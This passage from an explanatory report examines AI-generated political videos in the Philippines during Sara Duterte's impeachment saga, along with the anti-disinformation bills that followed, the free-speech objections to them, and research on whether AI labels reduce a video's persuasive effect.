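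Two other polls are consistent with this. In 2026, OCTA found that support for a trial was highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 77 per cent against 69 per cent overall, as reported in *Majority of Filipinos back impeach trial vs Sara Duterte*. However, that poll came a year later, after Duterte's accusers had filed new complaints. In April 2025, People's Tonight's *85% GUSTONG MATANGGAL VP SARA* reported that 85 per cent of college students in a poll by the Centre for Student Initiatives wanted her removed. This figure deserves much less weight because it comes from the group's Facebook page rather than an established pollster.

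The evidence leans against dela Rosa's caption but is not conclusive. The national surveys cover adults, so they leave out the age group he was praising, as the boys in the video appear to be schoolchildren.

### The AI fish vendor

An AI-generated character also spoke for the vice president's opponents. In another video that drew millions of views, an elderly woman selling fish scolds the "18 senators" who had voted to send the case back to the House. She says in Tagalog that when the poor steal, the senators want them locked up at once, but they protect a vice president who stole millions. The Peninsula's AFP story identified the video's creator as Bernard Senocip, 34, who said the eight-second clip took him about five minutes to make.

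Both videos present complaints of selective justice, from opposite sides, through speakers who suit the complaint. The schoolboys in one seem to have no stake in politics, and the poor woman in the other seems to know how the law treats the poor. Neither argument about unequal treatment depends on the speakers being real, but the woman's video is not evidence that fish vendors are angry with the Senate. She also states as fact that Duterte stole millions, which no court had established.

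Senocip told AFP that AI characters let people express political opinions without the harsh criticism common on social media. That explains why someone might want to remain anonymous, but an anonymous written post would give the same protection without inventing a witness. He also said such videos were fine "as long as you know your limitations and you're not misleading your viewers". His own Facebook upload is hard to defend by that standard, because it lacked the "created by AI" tag he had put on the TikTok version. AY GRABE's Facebook post at least carried the hashtag #AI.

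AY GRABE's administrator instead defended the video by claiming that the opinions came from real students. If they did, the video was a kind of re-enactment, and he could have said so in the post.

Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a non-profit that studies disinformation, told AFP that AI-generated people who seem ordinary can make beliefs look "more popular than they actually are". He said that in this case they also fostered distrust of the impeachment process. His first point applies to both the fish vendor and the students, even if their creators acted in good faith.

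Rules against deepfakes often do not cover such videos. Fortune contrasted them with an earlier deepfake in which an Indonesian party showed the late president Suharto endorsing its candidate. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, noted that companies such as OpenAI had promised to stop users from making deepfakes of real people, including candidates. He called the invented street interviews a "grey area" because they use no living person's likeness. Google did not reply when AFP asked whether it had safeguards against using Veo to spread misinformation.

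## Rules, research and AI videos from July 2025 to the 2026 trial

Philippine law remains unclear on invented interviewees. The House of Representatives passed a bill covering undisclosed AI media in June 2026, but the Senate had not yet approved it in September. There is no sign that this or any similar bill had become law by early December.

Parts of the government had been pressing for action all year. On 11 February, a Senate committee held a hearing on how Meta had handled a Facebook deepfake targeting the president (Digital Policy Alert, *Senate Committee on Public Information and Mass Media oversight inquiry into Meta*, 2026). In March, the Presidential Communications Office launched "Oplan Kontra Fake News", an initiative with news organisations (Chua, *More moves to regulate online disinformation*, 2026). In May, the NBI, which had brought the charges over the polvoron video, asked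 Congress for a clear legal basis to pursue troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI content (Escosio, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*, 2026).

### The House bill on false information

House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, combines 16 earlier proposals. Its lead author is Sandro Marcos, the president's eldest son and the House majority leader. Bulatlat's *Swift dev't of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026) reports that the House approved it on second reading on 26 May 2026, the same day the committee report came in. IFEX's *How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom* (2026) adds that the full text was not yet on the House website. The final vote on 3 June was 286 to 3, with seven abstentions.

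Under the bill, people who publish false information, or who finance or direct its spread, could go to prison for six to 12 years and be fined P500,000 to P2 million. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the information was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. They would also have to prove that the person specifically intended to cause "verifiable public harm" or a serious threat to national security. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Philippines: 'False Information' Bill Open to Abuse*, quotes the bill's requirement that the harm be "material" and "concrete", such as a risk to life or measurable economic damage, and not mere "confusion".

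According to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026), the bill covers AI-made images, video and audio if someone releases them without adequate disclosure, knowing that they are deceptive and intending the same kinds of harm.

Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026) reports that the bill would require platforms to set up a legal presence in the country, disclose political advertisements and paid campaigns, and publish yearly transparency reports. The Department of Information and Communications Technology could fine a large platform up to 6 per cent of its annual gross revenue for grave and repeated violations.

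### What the bills would mean for the student video

House Bill 9465 could cover a synthetic persona because its wording on synthetic media is not limited to real people. A separate ban on impersonation protects only real persons and institutions, so it could not apply to the students in the video, who impersonated nobody.

AY GRABE's administrator knew that his characters were AI-made, but that alone would not be enough to convict him under the bill. Prosecutors would also have to show that the hashtag #AI was not adequate disclosure and that he intended concrete harm to the public. Making an opinion look more popular than it is probably would not count as such harm. The bill also expressly protects political opinion and criticism of the government.

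Dela Rosa would have faced even less legal risk. According to Manila Bulletin, liking, sharing or reposting is punishable only if prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knowingly took part in the disinformation. Leaving the post up after commenters had corrected him might count as knowledge, but prosecutors would still need to prove intent to harm.

Accounts of the bill mention no special duty for officials who share false content. The closest provision, Section 16, requires government agencies to correct misleading public statements within a reasonable time. Josalee Deinla, secretary-general of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, points out in CIVICUS LENS's *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026) that the section sets no penalty. Because it covers agencies, it also probably wouldn't apply to a senator's own Facebook page. IFEX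 reports that Carlo Nazareno of the group Democracy.net.ph says the bill treats being a "media personality" as an aggravating circumstance. If he is right, a journalist could face a heavier penalty than a senator for the same post.

A narrower proposal, House Bill 250, deals only with deepfakes. Three members of the Revilla family filed it on 30 June 2025, two weeks after dela Rosa shared the video. Policy Observatory's *HB-00250* (2025), which reproduces the text, lists it as pending since that July. The bill defines a deepfake as media that realistically depicts "a person's speech or conduct that they did not engage in". That definition fits a fake of Marcos but fits an invented student poorly, because the student has no real speech or conduct to misrepresent.

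If a court did read "a person" to include invented people, House Bill 250 would be the stricter of the two bills. Anyone who "produces or distributes" a deepfake would have to include a clear disclosure, even if they only shared it. A deepfake would count as harmful if the person intended to deceive the public, even without concrete damage. Distributing one without disclosure could bring six to 12 years in prison and a fine of P2 million to P5 million. Like the larger bill, House Bill 250 has no provision on officials.

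UNTV News lists three Senate proposals, two by Vicente Sotto III against the deliberate spread of malicious false information and one by Robin Padilla that would criminalize troll farms. *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that none had advanced by August 2026 because the committee responsible had lost its chairman in a Senate leadership shake-up in June.

### The free-speech objections

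Critics object most to the government deciding what is false. Cepeda reported that 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists had signed a statement against the House bill. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center compared the bill's safeguards with those of the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020. He said that law also set a demanding test of intent, but prosecutors have since used it against government critics.

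Supporters reply that the bill's exemptions include journalism, satire, whistleblowing and academic work. House Speaker Faustino Dy III said the bill does not punish dissent or "honest mistakes". Sandro Marcos called the critics' concerns "actually very valid" but said the bill was not meant to censor anyone.

Deinla gives the most convincing answer to the exemptions. She says most of them work as defences, so they help only after an investigation has begun. By then the accused may have spent time in detention, paid for lawyers and lost work. The bill could therefore frighten many people into silence even if few are ever convicted.

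The student video gives some reason to take that worry seriously. According to Human Rights Watch, the bill would have large platforms coordinate with the Department of Information and Communications Technology on takedown requests without outside oversight. The department's spokesman had already suggested that dela Rosa could be liable for sharing the video. The video defended the president's main rival, so a government department could hardly be a neutral judge of whether it should stay online.

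The Senate proposals could go further. IFEX reports that one version would create a council, mostly of executive agencies, that could order content removed within 48 hours. Nazareno said the Supreme Court has ruled that such an order must come from a court. Another bill would give takedown powers to the justice department's cybercrime office, according to Deinla.

Deinla also thinks the House bill punishes the wrong people. Individual speakers would face prison, while the platforms that amplify their posts and profit from them would face only administrative penalties. In the student video's case, the bill would put more legal risk on an anonymous page administrator than on Facebook or the senator whose name gave the clip authority. She argues that if labels, corrections and limits on amplification can protect the public, the state has to explain why it also needs prison terms.

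### The postponed village elections

Election rules did not develop much further either, because the next election was postponed. Voters were due to choose village (barangay) and youth council officials on 2 November 2026, but on 24 September Marcos signed a law that moved the vote to November 2028. The law also lengthened village officers' terms from four years to five (Ramirez, 2026, *Marcos signs law postponing 2026 barangay, SK elections*). Comelec cancelled its preparations, including the filing of candidacies, so there was no campaign in which to enforce rules on AI.

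In October, a Facebook reel displaying the Supreme Court's logo claimed that the court had thrown out the law postponing the elections. The court had not done so, according to VERA Files' *SC did NOT junk law resetting BSKE to 2028* (2026). It later upheld the postponement over a dissent by Justice Alfredo Benjamin Caguioa, Murcia reported in *Caguioa questions Supreme Court ruling upholding BSKE postponement* (2026).

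### AI videos from both sides

Supporters of both camps kept using AI video. In an example from shortly before the student clip, a Facebook user posted 52 seconds of "protesters" on 4 June 2025 demanding that the Senate president, Francis "Chiz" Escudero, resign for delaying Duterte's trial. A synthetic narrator attributed the demand to "Filipino citizens". VERA Files' *Video, photos of protesters calling for Escudero's resignation are AI-generated* (2025) notes that progressive groups had marched to the Senate the day before. Public anger about the case was therefore real, but the crowds in the video were not evidence of how widespread it was.

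A page called "Juan Luna Blog" targeted dela Rosa himself with a video in which he dances in the Senate in a red robe, then takes it off and bares his belly. The caption was "Senador, Hukom, Payaso" (Senator, Judge, Clown). Prieto, writing for PressOne.PH, traced the video to a photo that dela Rosa had posted on 10 June 2025, the day he took his oath as a judge. In his caption, he joked that perhaps the ICC thought only its people could be judges. Thousands of viewers reacted to the video with "haha", so many may have taken it as mockery rather than news.

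On 30 April 2026 a Facebook page posted a fake eight-second clip in which Senator Migz Zubiri, standing among colleagues, says they are ready for Duterte's impeachment and adds that she does not know how to go along with the way this government operates. Someone had used AI to animate a photo that Zubiri had given to the media from a closed-door meeting. Zubiri denounced the clip two days later, and fact-checkers compared its robotic voice with his real one, according to VERA Files' *Clip of Zubiri, other senators saying they're 'ready to impeach' VP Sara is FAKE* (2026).

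The fourth video shows Marcos telling Jesus Crispin Remulla, the ombudsman, who prosecutes corruption by officials, to prioritize the case against Senator Rodante Marcoleta. A page that regularly posts AI content uploaded it on 1 July 2026 with the label "AI Parody". VERA Files' *Video of Marcos instructing Remulla to prioritize case vs Marcoleta is AI* (2026) reports that a pro-Duterte page and other users reposted it over the next six days with the label cropped out. The timing made the video more believable, because Remulla had announced plunder charges against Marcoleta on 29 June and the authorities arrested the senator on 6 July.

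| Video | Who appears | Side it favoured | Reach when checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests against Escudero | Invented crowds | Supporters of the trial | 274,000 views, with copies | VERA Files |
| Dela Rosa dancing | Dela Rosa | His critics | 5,800 reactions | Prieto |
| "Ready to impeach" | Zubiri and other senators | The Dutertes | 213,000 views | VERA Files |
| Marcos and the ombudsman | Marcos and Remulla | The Dutertes | 990,000 views for the reposts | VERA Files |

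None of these came close to the student video's roughly 16 million views, but four examples are too few to show which kind of fake usually spreads further.

In the Zubiri and Marcos fakes, the accused appear to confess that the authorities choose their targets for political reasons, which is much the same complaint the students made. A real confession would be far stronger evidence than a passer-by's opinion, so such a fake is more damaging if people believe it. Zubiri could at least deny his, but no real person could do so for the invented crowds.

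### Whether labels help

Two of the four videos had labels that were lost when the videos were copied. The person who posted the Escudero video told Facebook that it might contain AI, and the app added an "AI info" notice. Other pages then made a collage from its frames and passed the protests off as real. Reposts of the Marcos video had the label cropped out. House Bill 250 would make it an offence to remove a required disclosure, the provision that best fits the Marcos reposts.

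Even a label that stays in place may not make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, or to whether people judged the message accurate or would share it, even though 94.6 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

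This fits one half of dela Rosa's defence, since people seem to weigh an argument in much the same way whoever wrote it. But the participants read text that was not presented as a witness's account. A label on the student video would also have told viewers that no young people were speaking, and the experiment did not test the effect of that information.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) came closer to testing it in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Some were first warned that the video was fake. Most of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task had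 encouraged this.

Their videos resemble the Marcos clip more than the student interview, since a confession is about the speaker's own acts. The samples were also small. A warning is easier to miss on Facebook than in an experiment, because a small notice or hashtag competes for attention with the video and the sharer's own words. Neither study measured how well a label works when a trusted politician vouches for the video.

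### The second impeachment and dela Rosa's disappearance

The first impeachment case against Duterte never reached a trial on the evidence. The Supreme Court threw out the articles in July 2025, and the Senate archived them in August. The House impeached her again in May 2026 on four charges: unexplained wealth, misuse of confidential funds, bribery, and the assassination threat. The trial opened on 6 July.

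In October the prosecutors dropped three of the charges to speed up the trial, according to ABC News' *Philippine vice president testifies in her impeachment trial* (2026), an Associated Press story. They kept the charge of unexplained wealth, which they said was enough to convict Duterte. They allege that she failed to report wealth as the law requires and that she and her husband had prohibited business interests. The charge about confidential funds, which the boy in the video had called selective, is therefore no longer before the court.

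Duterte, who calls the proceedings political persecution, took the witness stand on 4 December 2026. The Senate had not reached a verdict by then. Duterte is also on bail in a separate criminal case over the threat.

Dela Rosa was not at the trial to judge the vice president. He went into hiding after the ICC made its warrant for him public in May 2026, and the Associated Press still described him as in hiding on the day she testified. The warrant names him as a co-perpetrator in the case against Rodrigo Duterte. Neither the warrant nor the charges against the vice president are related to the student video.

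Two other senators allied with Duterte were in detention on corruption charges, and a third had gone abroad while facing possible charges. Duterte told the court that senators had been "forced out" because nobody could be sure they would vote guilty. But the two-thirds threshold for conviction counts all senators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to acquit and does not in itself make a conviction easier.
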